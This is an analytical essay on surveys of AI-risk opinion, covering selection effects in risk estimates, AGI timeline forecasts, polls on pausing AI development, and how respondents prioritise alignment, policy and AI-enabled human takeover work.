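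Neither correlation shows that knowledge causes worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Better evidence comes from a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics read and debate each other's arguments over several weeks in 2023. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The sceptics' estimate barely changed even after they had heard the arguments, but the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

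It is also unclear which kind of knowledge should count. O'Donovan's team expects the people closest to a technology to be the most uncertain about it, and those slightly further away to find it more impressive. On this view, the researchers who build AI systems are the informed group. But knowing how to train a model doesn't necessarily help anyone predict what a far more capable one would do, and AI researchers have no particular record of forecasting well.

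### Is it due to selection?

The other explanation is that worried people choose to work on AI risk. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the rest put it at 5%. One in five of the worried group goes into AI safety, compared with one in 200 of the others. The safety field then has 100 worried members and about 48 others, so its median estimate is 50%, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

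The answers of the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed clearly reflect who chose to attend. Before the event began, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe, on a question adapted from AI Impacts, was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The audience had no obvious advantage in technical knowledge. Kestin and Soares also mention smaller differences, such as the two years between the surveys and an added phrase about development going ahead "unimpeded", but these seem unlikely to explain a 34-point gap.

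A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay that cites Bensinger's results, compared citing them to citing specialists in the philosophy of religion as evidence that most philosophers believe in God. Most of those specialists do believe in God, but believers are more likely to choose that field. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had entered the field without a view, though they may still be right.

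AI researchers are also a self-selected group. They may be unusually optimistic, because someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to help build it. Selection could also affect which researchers answer surveys. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI would be less likely to open the survey. Only 15% of those contacted took part.

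The lowest of the shares of researchers giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment was 41%. If those researchers had been three times as likely as others to answer, the share among everyone contacted would be only 19%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is so large. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. The median was still 5% among people who had given the subject little or no thought, who were unlikely to have taken part out of concern. By comparison, O'Donovan's team got usable answers from about 4% of the people they invited.

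This evidence makes it unlikely that the 5% median arose because worried researchers were more likely to take part. It does less to rule out that some researchers ignored the survey because they distrusted it. In 2024, 12 people told AI Impacts why they didn't want to take part. Two of them wanted, among other things, to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely calls to slow AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. People with those objections would probably have given low probabilities, but 12 replies out of tens of thousands of invitations are too few to show how common such refusals are.

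If concerned researchers did answer more often, correcting for that would lower the outsiders' estimates and widen the gap with the Summit. The gap could instead come from selection in who works on AI risk and gets invited to meetings about it. This selection probably explains more of the gap than knowledge does, since the concerned and sceptical forecasters remained far apart after studying the same arguments. But nobody has tracked people's estimates from before they entered the field, which would be the best test.

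Selection may also affect which risks people worry about. The researcher Ben Garfinkel noticed, in a post on the EA Forum, that the existential risk community worries most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable to give a new danger a probability of around 10% on first hearing of it. If analysis then lowers that estimate for some dangers but is too difficult for others, the hard-to-analyse ones will end up ranked highest, partly because nobody has been able to rule them out.

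### The charge that the Summit was an echo chamber

One commenter on the Summit results accused the organisers of inviting people who mostly shared a set of ideas, giving them essays by prominent members of the same group, polling them, and presenting the results as the views of AI safety's leaders. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

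An organiser accepted that the event had selected people concerned about existential risk, but thought the commenter had overstated the influence of the essays. The attendees' votes soon determined which essays the organisers featured. Probably many people had thought about the questions beforehand and many had filled in the survey before reading much of the material, though the organiser didn't have full data on this.

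The accusation was mainly about how attendees wanted to divide resources, since several of the essays argued for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans. It applies less directly to the risk estimates, which ranged from 5% to 95%. People who had absorbed a shared view would probably have given more similar answers.

A wider range of guests also might not have lowered the median. Another commenter listed five groups with distinct outlooks that the organisers might have missed, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. More people from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised the median, while more academics would probably have lowered it.

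The lowest answer at the Summit was 5%, whereas at least half of the AI researchers who answered the most similar AI Impacts question said 5% or less. Summit attendees disagreed about whether the risk is moderate or overwhelming, but none of those who answered thought it was very small.

### Whether people have a stable probability at all

The commenter who brought up philosophers of religion also doubted that most machine-learning researchers have a settled probability of an AI catastrophe. They will give a number if a survey requires one, but many distrust abstract arguments without direct evidence, and they may not normally consider extinction. This would explain why researchers can put the risk at 5% or 10% and keep working as if it were zero.

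Some evidence suggests that such numbers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when the researchers first mentioned examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents would react so strongly. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number should write 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to interpret as rounded versions of tiny probabilities.

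Specialists aren't sure of their numbers either. Many of Bensinger's respondents said their estimates were unstable or might change with more thought. In the 2020 scenarios survey, respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (picking at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die).

Some of the instability in these estimates may come from social pressure. One respondent to the 2020 survey later recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes they expected reputable effective altruists to put at 10%. They gave their real number because they believed the survey was anonymous. In conversation, though, they had noticed themselves giving unusually low probabilities for advanced AI arriving soon when they thought a high one would put the other person off.

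## How soon advanced AI is expected and how fast it should come

Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and still disagree about how urgent the problem is. If one expects AGI in 2030 and the other in 2060, the second can support a research programme that needs twenty years, while the first would think it certain to finish too late. The first also loses more by waiting a year to start, because a year is a much larger part of the time left before AGI.

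People who expect AGI soon don't necessarily think catastrophe is likely. Someone may expect AGI within five years and think that making it safe will be fairly easy, while someone who expects it in forty years may think humanity will probably fail to make it safe however long it has.

People who agree that time may be short can also draw different conclusions. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, most alignment researchers expected AGI to be more than five years away. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop suggested funding some faster research in case that forecast was wrong. A commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), a post about a Washington conference run by the campaign group PauseAI US, thought AI's abilities were so far ahead of alignment that researchers probably couldn't solve the problem in time, even with far more resources. The commenter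 gave this as a reason to support technical safety research only cautiously.

### The Summit's dates

In February 2026, the 59 Summit attendees gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The median was 2033, with half of the answers between 2031 and 2036 and a full range of 2027 to 2045. About 22% of attendees saw at least even odds of AGI by 2030, and 73% did by 2035. Forty-eight also gave a year for a 25% chance, with a median of 2030.

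For an attendee who gave both median answers, a project has about a one in four chance of coming too late if it produces results in 2030, and about an even chance if it does so in 2033. This assumes that the deadline is the arrival of AGI. The deadline would be later for someone who expects humans to stay in control for years afterwards, and earlier for someone who thinks developers will make the decisive choices before AGI arrives.

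The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of them, that can fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition would be met once such systems could be built, even if no employer had yet bought one.

The definition includes physical work, which pushed the answers later. One attendee pointed out that more than 10% of roles, including builder, barber and waiter, probably need something like a human body, so an AI that could do every office job still wouldn't qualify. Another would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, because they expected robots to be the last obstacle. If everyone had made the same adjustment, the median for computer jobs would have been between 2030 and 2032. A third attendee noted that many arguments for long timelines concern how slowly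 new technology spreads through the economy, which is irrelevant to this definition.

The narrow spread of answers can make respondents seem more certain than they are. A commenter on the results cited January 2026 forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their ranges for the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) were 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. Another commenter replied that these ranges show how unsure one person is, whereas the survey measures how much people's middle estimates differ. A hundred people could all answer 2033 while each thinking that 2080 was quite possible.

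Selection probably also makes the Summit's median earlier than it would be among equally well-informed people outside the field.

### Timelines and risk

Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.25, which means that differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

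Risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 points, so an attendee who expected AGI one standard deviation earlier than average (roughly four years, judging by the spread of dates) would, on average, have put the risk about 6 points above the mean. With only 59 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong slightly more than one time in twenty.

If the relationship is real, one likely reason is that early AGI leaves less time to prepare. Another is that people who think AI is improving very fast may also expect it to become harder to control, in which case more time might not lower their risk estimates much. The deadline in the risk question can't explain much of the relationship, because attendees estimated the risk before 2100, and even the latest AGI date, 2045, leaves 55 years for something to go wrong.

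### Dates from LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong's census has included a question about the year of the singularity since its early rounds. The median answer was 2080 in the 2016 census and 2040 in both the 2023 and 2024 censuses. In those two rounds, a quarter of respondents expected it by 2032 or 2033, and another quarter expected it in 2060 or later.

Medians are much more reliable than means here. In 2024 the mean of 201 answers was the year 2677. When the organiser removed eight answers that were in the past or after 3000, the mean fell to 2062, but the median stayed at 2040.

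Progress in AI is the obvious explanation for the shift of 40 years, though without comparable figures between 2016 and 2022 it is impossible to say which advances changed people's minds. The census wording has barely changed, so it can't explain the shift. The respondents have changed a great deal, but that probably isn't the main reason. In each of the five surveys up to 2016, a quarter of respondents gave 2150 or later, even though the number taking part varied between about 1,100 and 3,100. By 2022, more than three-quarters gave a date earlier than the 2016 median.

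The 2023 respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". Their median answer was 2030, ten years before their median for the singularity. Thirty-one of them answered 2023 or earlier, apparently because GPT-4 could already do some such tasks, and the organiser acknowledged that the wording gave them some grounds for this. Excluding those answers did not change the median.

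In late 2025, *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* asked EA Forum users both questions. The median answer was 2035 for AI that can do experts' intellectual tasks and between 2037 and 2040 for the singularity. EA Forum voters expected the first milestone later, and the second slightly sooner, than LessWrong users had two years earlier. The pollster suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to vote, in which case effective altruists as a whole would give later dates.

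Some sceptics wouldn't give a date. One commenter on the polls thought the chance of AGI by 2035 was far below 1 in 10,000, but had no idea how to choose a median year. The commenter argued that scientists don't yet have a correct theory of intelligence, so nobody can know how long it will take to build one. The commenter also got 2158 and then 2083 from a random number generator, and asked why anyone should trust a forecaster's date more than those.

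This is a reasonable objection to precise medians, but it fits poorly with the commenter's own forecast. If nobody can predict when researchers will solve a problem, it is hard to be more than 99.99% sure that they won't solve it within ten years. The comment also suggests a bias in these polls. They leave out people who refuse to name a year, many of whom probably expect AGI late or have no expectation at all.

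The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey also didn't give dates, but rated their agreement with statements that AGI and superintelligence would arrive within five years. Most didn't expect either by early 2029, though they wrongly predicted that their colleagues did. This differs less from the Summit's results than it seems to. Only 22% of Summit attendees gave AGI even odds by 2030, so most might also have disagreed that it would arrive within five years, even though many gave it a one in four chance by 2030.

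### Why the milestones don't fit on one line

It is tempting to read these answers as a single forecast that has moved about over the years.

| Group | Milestone | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2016 | Singularity | 2080 |
| LessWrong, 2023 | AI can do experts' intellectual tasks | 2030 |
| LessWrong, 2023 and 2024 | Singularity | 2040 |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | AGI | More than five years away |
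| EA Forum voters, 2025 | AI can do experts' intellectual tasks | 2035 |
| EA Forum voters, 2025 | Singularity | 2037–2040 |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | AI could automate over 90% of job roles | 2033 |

The forecasts in the table are for different milestones, so the swings of up to ten years in the last column between 2023 and 2026 may not reflect changes in people's expectations. An AI that can do experts' intellectual work might be unable to fix a roof, and neither ability amounts to a singularity. "Singularity" also has several meanings. The EA Forum pollster mentioned a point beyond which nobody can predict events and an explosive growth of the economy. One voter took it to mean that physical resources would double every year or faster, which might take years longer than AGI.

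Small differences in how a question defines advanced AI can change forecasts a lot. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. The two dates should be fairly close, since occupations consist largely of tasks. With the Summit's threshold of 90% of roles, forecasters also don't have to predict when machines could do the last few jobs, which could take much longer than the rest.

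The questions also differ in how sure a respondent has to be. Summit attendees and EA Forum voters gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, while LessWrong respondents gave the year by which they thought something would happen. A cautious person might answer the LessWrong question with a year by which they were nearly certain.

Subtracting one median from another can mislead even when the same people answered both questions. EA Forum voters also said when they expected the world to "get crazy", which could mean mass unemployment, political unrest or AI upsetting their own plans. The median date for this was about a year after the median date for AI that could do experts' tasks. But when the pollster compared each person's two answers, the typical gap was about three years. Suppose one person expects expert-level AI in 2030 and craziness in 2033, a second expects them in 2034 and 2037,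 and a third expects them in 2040 and 2035. The medians are 2034 and 2035, only a year apart, but two of the three people expect a gap of three years.

### AI progress since the surveys

AI progress should change a forecaster's timeline only if it is faster or slower than they expected, and for 2025 there is a fairly direct check on this. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey, run between November 2024 and January 2025, in which 421 people forecast the coming year's progress. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much attention the public would pay. If Summit attendees followed AI as closely as these forecasters, 2025's technical progress probably didn't surprise them much, and their answers in February 2026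 already took it into account.

Those answers can't reflect AI progress since February, though. If AI has improved at computer work faster than attendees expected, they would probably give earlier dates for that work today, but might not change their dates for the construction and haircuts that also count towards the Summit's 90%.

LessWrong's 2023 respondents and AE Studio's alignment researchers answered before GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so their answers are more dated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists all three among the AI models that arrived within a single year. EA Forum voters answered after all three had come out and still gave a later date for AI doing experts' tasks than LessWrong's respondents had, so the two groups probably differed to begin with. New model releases can't be used to test the 2040 median for the singularity,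 partly because people define the word so differently.

### Should AI development slow down?

Someone who expects AGI soon might want to speed up safety work, slow down AI, or both. Some critics have accused effective altruists and rationalists of wanting to accelerate AI, and others have accused them of wanting to stop it. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) asked EA Forum users to place themselves on a 21-point scale, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI, and received 39 votes.

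| Position | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% | 8 |
| Other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate AI in a safer US lab | 5% | 2 |

Fifteen voters (38%) wanted to pause now or never build AGI, and two wanted to speed up. The voters were self-selected, and even a random sample of effective altruists this size would have a margin of error of about 15 points on the 38%. The poll makes it unlikely that most effective altruists want faster AI, but it doesn't show whether most want a pause.

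Some votes also didn't fully match the voters' views. One person who voted at the far end of the scale said they did so to stress the importance of slowing down enough, not to call for a total shutdown. The results probably count that vote among the five for never building AGI. Another voter chose moderate regulation, then realised they would also support a pause after a major disaster or mass unemployment. Those options were further along the scale, and a single vote couldn't record both views.

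*Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a parallel poll on LessWrong, avoided this problem by letting people agree or disagree with each position separately. About 30 people voted. The most popular position was an immediate pause if every country joined in. Voters also strongly supported making progress very slow, or pausing if AI caused a major disaster or began to greatly speed up AI research. They strongly opposed never building AGI, and a pause by one country alone had almost no net support. Most of these voters seem to want AGI eventually, and their support for a pause depends heavily on whether other countries would pause too.

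Support for a pause can also depend on the state of AI at the time. One possible trigger mentioned in the polls was a tenfold speed-up in AI progress. A voter who would wait for that speed-up could oppose a pause in August 2025 and favour one later without changing their mind about the policy.

### When a delay is worth it

In the comments on the EA Forum polls, Denkenberger compared the risk of building superintelligence now with the risk of waiting. Denkenberger assumed that other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, that superintelligence would remove them, and that building it now carries a 10% risk. Under these assumptions, waiting ten years adds about 1% of risk from other causes, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI to below about 9%.

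People should therefore favour the delay by a wide margin if they think ten more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, and oppose it if they think the research would achieve almost nothing. The calculation counts only existential risk, so it leaves out the lives that more advanced AI might save in the meantime.

The user MichaelDickens doubted that AI would reduce the other dangers. Widely available AI could make biological weapons easier to build, though a single dominant superintelligence might reduce the danger if it didn't kill everyone first. Denkenberger agreed that nuclear and pandemic risks would probably rise in the years before superintelligence, but expected them to be largely solved afterwards. He worried that a pause could become permanent, make AI more dangerous once it ended, or use up the only chance to pause. He thought a pause could be worth those risks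 if AI progress became much faster than it was in August 2025.

Matthew Barnett, who voted for neither regulation nor subsidy, thought existing AI systems were about as risky as smartphones and should stay mostly unregulated for now. Barnett expected more capable AI agents to need legal liability rules and economic rights of their own, but worried that even these measures might hold the technology back too much.

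### Alignment researchers on a pause

AE Studio's 2024 survey had a larger sample but covered only alignment researchers. Berg and colleagues report that more than 60% of about 125 respondents agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development".

A commenter pointed out that this statement combines two proposals. If 20% of researchers want a pause and another 45% want only a dramatic slowdown, 65% will agree with the statement. AE Studio replied that it had wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable. The result answers that question, but it doesn't measure how many support a full pause.

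Support also depended on whom the survey counted as an alignment researcher. Another commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* used AE Studio's public data to compare respondents who had published a paper with those who hadn't. About 55% of the published researchers supported the statement, compared with about 75% of the rest. A majority of each group wanted AI to slow down, but overall support would probably be lower in a survey of established researchers only.

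### Working at AI companies

In a second EA Forum poll, on what individuals may do, 18 to 20 of the 27 voters thought it was acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, depending on how one counts votes that fell between two positions. About half of them thought this included jobs that make AI more capable, and the rest thought only safety jobs were acceptable. Seven voters thought it was wrong to invest in AI companies, four thought it was wrong to pay for AI, and two thought it was wrong to use it at all.

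The number opposed to investing is probably too low. The scale treated investing as more acceptable than taking a safety job, so the results count anyone who voted for a safety job as also accepting investment. One voter, Jason, said he would accept a safety job at a safer company but not investment. LessWrong voters, who could judge each action separately, also tended to think it was acceptable to do safety work, even at less safe companies, and to pay for AI, but not to invest in it.

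Jason also pointed out that the poll concerned what is permissible, which is a lower standard than what would do the most good. A person could therefore think it permissible for someone to work at an AI company, yet advise against it and want governments to slow the industry down.

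## Whether AI safety work can succeed and which work is favoured

Ten more years before superintelligence would be worth having only if safety researchers made progress in that time. Survey organisers have rarely asked whether they would. More often they ask whether the field is on track, how much danger comes from doing too little research, or which projects deserve more resources. These questions measure different things, and not all the answers are judgements of tractability.

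### Solvable, on track and worth more money

"Alignment is solvable" means that some achievable amount of work would make advanced AI safe. "Current work is on track" means that the work people will do anyway will be enough and will be finished in time. The claim a donor cares about, "more money would help", means that the next dollar would noticeably reduce the risk.

People can accept almost any combination of the three. Someone may see little use for more money because they think the field is on track to solve the problem without it, or because they think the field is too far behind for more money to prevent failure. The case for donating is usually strongest somewhere between these two views.

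Researchers quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* hold several of these combinations. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. By that estimate, further alignment research could now lower the risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points, about a seventh of the reduction possible under his earlier estimate.

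Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, so a donor who agrees might fund policy work instead of research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He told Transformer that basic methods for using AI to help supervise stronger AI had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he hoped. This comparison of effort with results is about the closest the article comes to evidence of tractability. But Greenblatt also expects many methods to start failing once AI far exceeds human ability, so success so far may be a poor guide to later results.

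*Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a rare direct measure of whether experts think AI safety work can succeed. Experts rated how far they agreed that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress in a given area of AI reliability and security. The researchers called this tractability and multiplied it by importance to get each area's "promise".

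Because the question specifies a sum of money instead of a percentage increase, it mixes tractability with neglectedness. Ten million dollars would double the budget of an area that was going to spend $10 million over those two years, but would add only 1% to an area that was going to spend $1 billion. Specifying a sum suits a funder, who wants to know what the money would do. But the ratings measure strength of agreement instead of expected progress. An expert who is certain of a modest advance may agree more strongly than one who sees a one in five chance of a breakthrough, even if the chance of a breakthrough is worth more. The ratings also compare areas of AI research only with one another, so a donor can't use them to judge whether AI safety is more tractable than malaria.

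### Alignment researchers on their own field

Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey did not think current research was "on track to solve alignment before we get to AGI", and their most common answer was "somewhat disagree". They also generally doubted that existing research covers the range of plausible approaches well.

The first statement combines a forecast about research with one about when AGI will arrive. Suppose two researchers both expect a solution in 2040, but one expects AGI in 2045 and the other in 2035. The first will agree with the statement and the second will disagree, though they have the same opinion of the research. Most respondents expected AGI to be more than five years away, so they weren't pessimistic merely because they thought time had almost run out.

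Berg and colleagues concluded that researchers should pursue additional approaches. The doubts about coverage support this, but someone who thinks the field is off track could also want more people working on the existing approaches, or slower AI development. AE Studio specialises in neglected approaches and so has an interest in the conclusion, as it acknowledges in its write-up.

Respondents also rated how promising they found different kinds of research. The order, from most to least promising, was:

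1. Evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do, and interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside them.
2. Methods for improving present-day systems, such as removing deception or making their goals more robust.
3. Getting AI systems to solve alignment themselves.
4. More theoretical work, such as designs that are provably safe.

Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because they bring quick, measurable and prestigious results, and that the field may get stuck on them because they are comfortable. The survey can't test this. Researchers might equally have chosen them because visible progress is a good sign that a problem is tractable. They may also have rated their own specialities highly, in which case the ranking partly reflects what the field was already doing.

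Alignment research can also do harm if it makes AI more capable. Respondents generally disagreed that researchers should avoid any alignment work that might do this, though they expected their colleagues to agree. Berg and colleagues suggest this is because AI companies are moving so fast that alignment researchers could hardly speed them up. Someone who gives this harm more weight would have to subtract it from the research's benefits.

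About 60% of the respondents had been involved in alignment for less than two years. One person who started the survey thought its "alignment researchers" were probably very different from the people most readers would picture. The results may not match the views of the people who run the main research programmes, though newcomers' views can still be right.

### What too little research implies

Respondents to Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey gave a median probability of 20% to the future losing most of its value because humanity does too little technical safety research. A high answer implies some optimism about alignment, because the respondent must think that enough research would have prevented the loss.

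Since respondents compared the real future with one that included a 200-year research effort, the answer is roughly the amount of risk that such an effort would remove. Here are three imaginary respondents:

| View of alignment | Risk as things are | Risk after the huge effort | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, but far too little work is under way | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| Close to impossible | 30% | 28% | 2% |
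| Nearly solved already | 3% | 1% | 2% |

The last two give the same answer although one expects disaster and the other doesn't. A low answer is therefore weak evidence about solvability unless we also know the respondent's overall estimate of the risk. High answers are more informative. At least half of respondents thought the huge effort would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points or more, so they can't have considered the problem wholly unsolvable.

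One respondent in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* put the risk from too little research at 26% and the risk from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended at 66%. The respondent gave three reasons for the gap, only one of which was that alignment might be unsolvable. The other two were that the developers of advanced AI might apply a solution badly or ignore it, and that safe systems might always be less capable and lose out to unsafe ones.

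Another respondent, who gave 15% and 30%, imagined the researchers handing a blueprint to whoever was building AGI. This person would have raised the first figure to about 30% if the same careful researchers built the system themselves. A third respondent thought that a civilisation willing to pause for such an enormous project would also be willing to accept less competitive AI systems, in which case much of the benefit might come from its patience.

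None of this shows how much good a little more research would do. Ten thousand people working for 200 years is 2 million researcher-years. If the field would otherwise manage 2,000 (an invented figure), the project is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. If each doubling removes the same amount of risk, an answer of 20% implies about 2 points per doubling, which would be an enormous benefit from a few thousand extra researcher-years. But a respondent could also answer 20% while believing that nothing works until the eighth doubling, in which case the first doubling would remove no risk.

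### Where Summit attendees want more resources

The Summit's attendees said whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various risks and fields. The organisers scored the answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

| Risk or field | Mean score |
|---|---|
| People using AI to take over, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
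| "Better futures" work, meant to make the future go well and not merely to avoid disaster | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 attendees (73%) wanted more or much more for AI-enabled human takeover. The score for misaligned AI is harder to distinguish from indifference. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1, which would be typical for a scale like this, chance could easily move the average of 59 people by 0.14 in either direction, but it could hardly account for +0.78.

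The average was near zero, but views differed with when attendees expected AGI. Those who thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while those who gave later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. The median date was 2033, so at most 29 people were in the earlier group. The organisers attribute the overall lean towards fewer resources almost entirely to the later group.

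One possible reason is that people who expect AGI soon think researchers have to do the remaining alignment work now, whereas those who expect it later think AI companies and future recruits will do much of it. Another is that people who think alignment is hard tend to expect AGI sooner, as the weak correlation between early dates and high risk estimates suggests. The survey can't separate these explanations.

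Attendees also chose up to three sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the US were chosen most often. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth of 14, and about nine people (15%) chose it. If everyone had used all three picks and chosen at random, each sub-field would have averaged 21%.

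That is a poor result for technical research, but it doesn't mean that 85% of attendees think it is useless or overfunded. A sub-field that everyone ranked fourth would get no votes. One attendee said they had rated the risk categories mainly by neglectedness, because all of them were extremely important and needed more support. Others may have chosen sub-fields the same way and passed over technical research because it already gets a lot of support.

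Some attendees may also expect AI systems to do most alignment research before long, and so see less reason to pay more people to do it now. In essays written for the meeting, attendees disagreed over whether automating the research is a real strategy or just a hope. They agreed much more that talent, rather than funding, currently limits the field. If so, doubling grants may produce weaker projects instead of twice the progress, and donors could achieve a lot by finding good people to run new organisations. For this reason, one attendee wanted recruiters to concentrate on experienced people, and thought that most existing fellowships work like internship programmes for AI companies.

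The commenter who accused the organisers of creating an echo chamber objected mainly to these answers. The essays on AI-enabled human takeover may have somewhat raised that topic's score of +0.78, but attendees had voted heavily for those essays, so the essays seem unlikely to have created the score.

### A fixed or a growing budget

The same critic also objected that attendees may have understood "margin" in the allocation question in two ways. Some seem to have voted for more of everything, as if new money were arriving, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where giving more to one field means giving less to another.

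Suppose an attendee believes that the next $1 million would do 9 units of good if spent on human takeover, 7 on better futures, 5 on misaligned AI and 3 outside these fields. If the budget is growing, all three fields should get more money, because it would do more good there than where it is now. If the budget is fixed, the best change is to move money from misaligned AI to human takeover, which gains 4 units per $1 million, and keep funding for better futures the same.

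| Field | Good done by next $1 million | Answer with a growing budget | Answer with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | 9 | Much more (+2) | More (+1) |
| Better futures | 7 | More (+1) | The same (0) |
| Misaligned AI | 5 | More (+1) | Less (−1) |

This person has the same beliefs in both columns, but answers "more" on misaligned AI when assuming a growing budget and "less" when assuming a fixed one. If every attendee shared these beliefs, and 43% assumed a growing budget while 57% assumed a fixed one, misaligned AI would average −0.14, the same as the Summit's result, even though nobody thought the work was a waste of money.

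So it matters little that the Summit's score is negative. The order of the fields is more reliable, because human takeover comes first and misaligned AI last (or tied for last) whichever budget people have in mind. The objection also doesn't explain the split by timelines, unless people who expect AGI soon were more likely to imagine a growing budget. And it hardly affects the choice of three sub-fields, because everyone had to leave out most of the list.

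### Exchange rates between projects

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked blog readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in making grants, to value each outcome in units of one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme like MATS. The survey used these exchange rates to avoid vague words like "more". Of 61 responses, 50 passed the checks.

The median respondent thought $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker was worth eight such researchers, or $125,000 each. Commenters worked out several other ratios, from which one can reconstruct these median values:

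| Outcome | Value in technical researchers |
|---|---|
| US AI policy improves by 5 percentage points | 65 |
| A big AI company's attitude to safety improves by 5 percentage points | 20 |
| One extraordinary policy person | 15 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| One academic working on technical AI safety | 5 |
| One good video explainer | 2 |
| One typical AI journalist | 1.2 |
| One typical policy person | 0.7 |

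(The blogger added the question about companies partway through, so fewer people answered it.)

A commenter found the results far too pessimistic about public policy. On these figures, a 5-point improvement in US policy is worth about $8.1 million, or 13 academics. The commenter thought this absurd because the US government has a $6 trillion budget and can make binding rules for all the leading AI developers.

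Another commenter, who mostly agreed, offered a counterargument. The best AI think tanks ask for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seem fairly influential, so a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to buy a 5-point improvement. If so, respondents were right to value the $8 million and the improvement about equally, however much the improvement matters. The exchange rate would reflect how cheaply donors can change policy, and a low price would make policy work look better. The argument's weak point is its assumption that think tanks can move national policy that far for so little money.

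The definition of "5 percentage points" may explain some of the disagreement. The blogger defined it as a shift in the centre of the range of likely US policies, from the 50th percentile of outcomes to the 55th, by the respondent's own standards. Respondents who think US policy could either prevent or cause a catastrophe will see a much bigger difference between those percentiles than respondents who expect it to be mediocre almost regardless. A third commenter, once shown the definition, said they would probably still choose 32.5 good video explainers over the policy improvement, because the policies they considered likely didn't vary much.

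The policy people in the survey were also hard to compare with the technical ones. One commenter thought that the typical policy person described was badly underqualified, that the extraordinary one was overqualified, and that the survey left out anyone in between who had simply worked in government long enough to know how it works. The commenter considered such a person worth more than ten of the typical ones. The gap between 0.7 and 15 in the table may reflect the job descriptions more than any view of policy.

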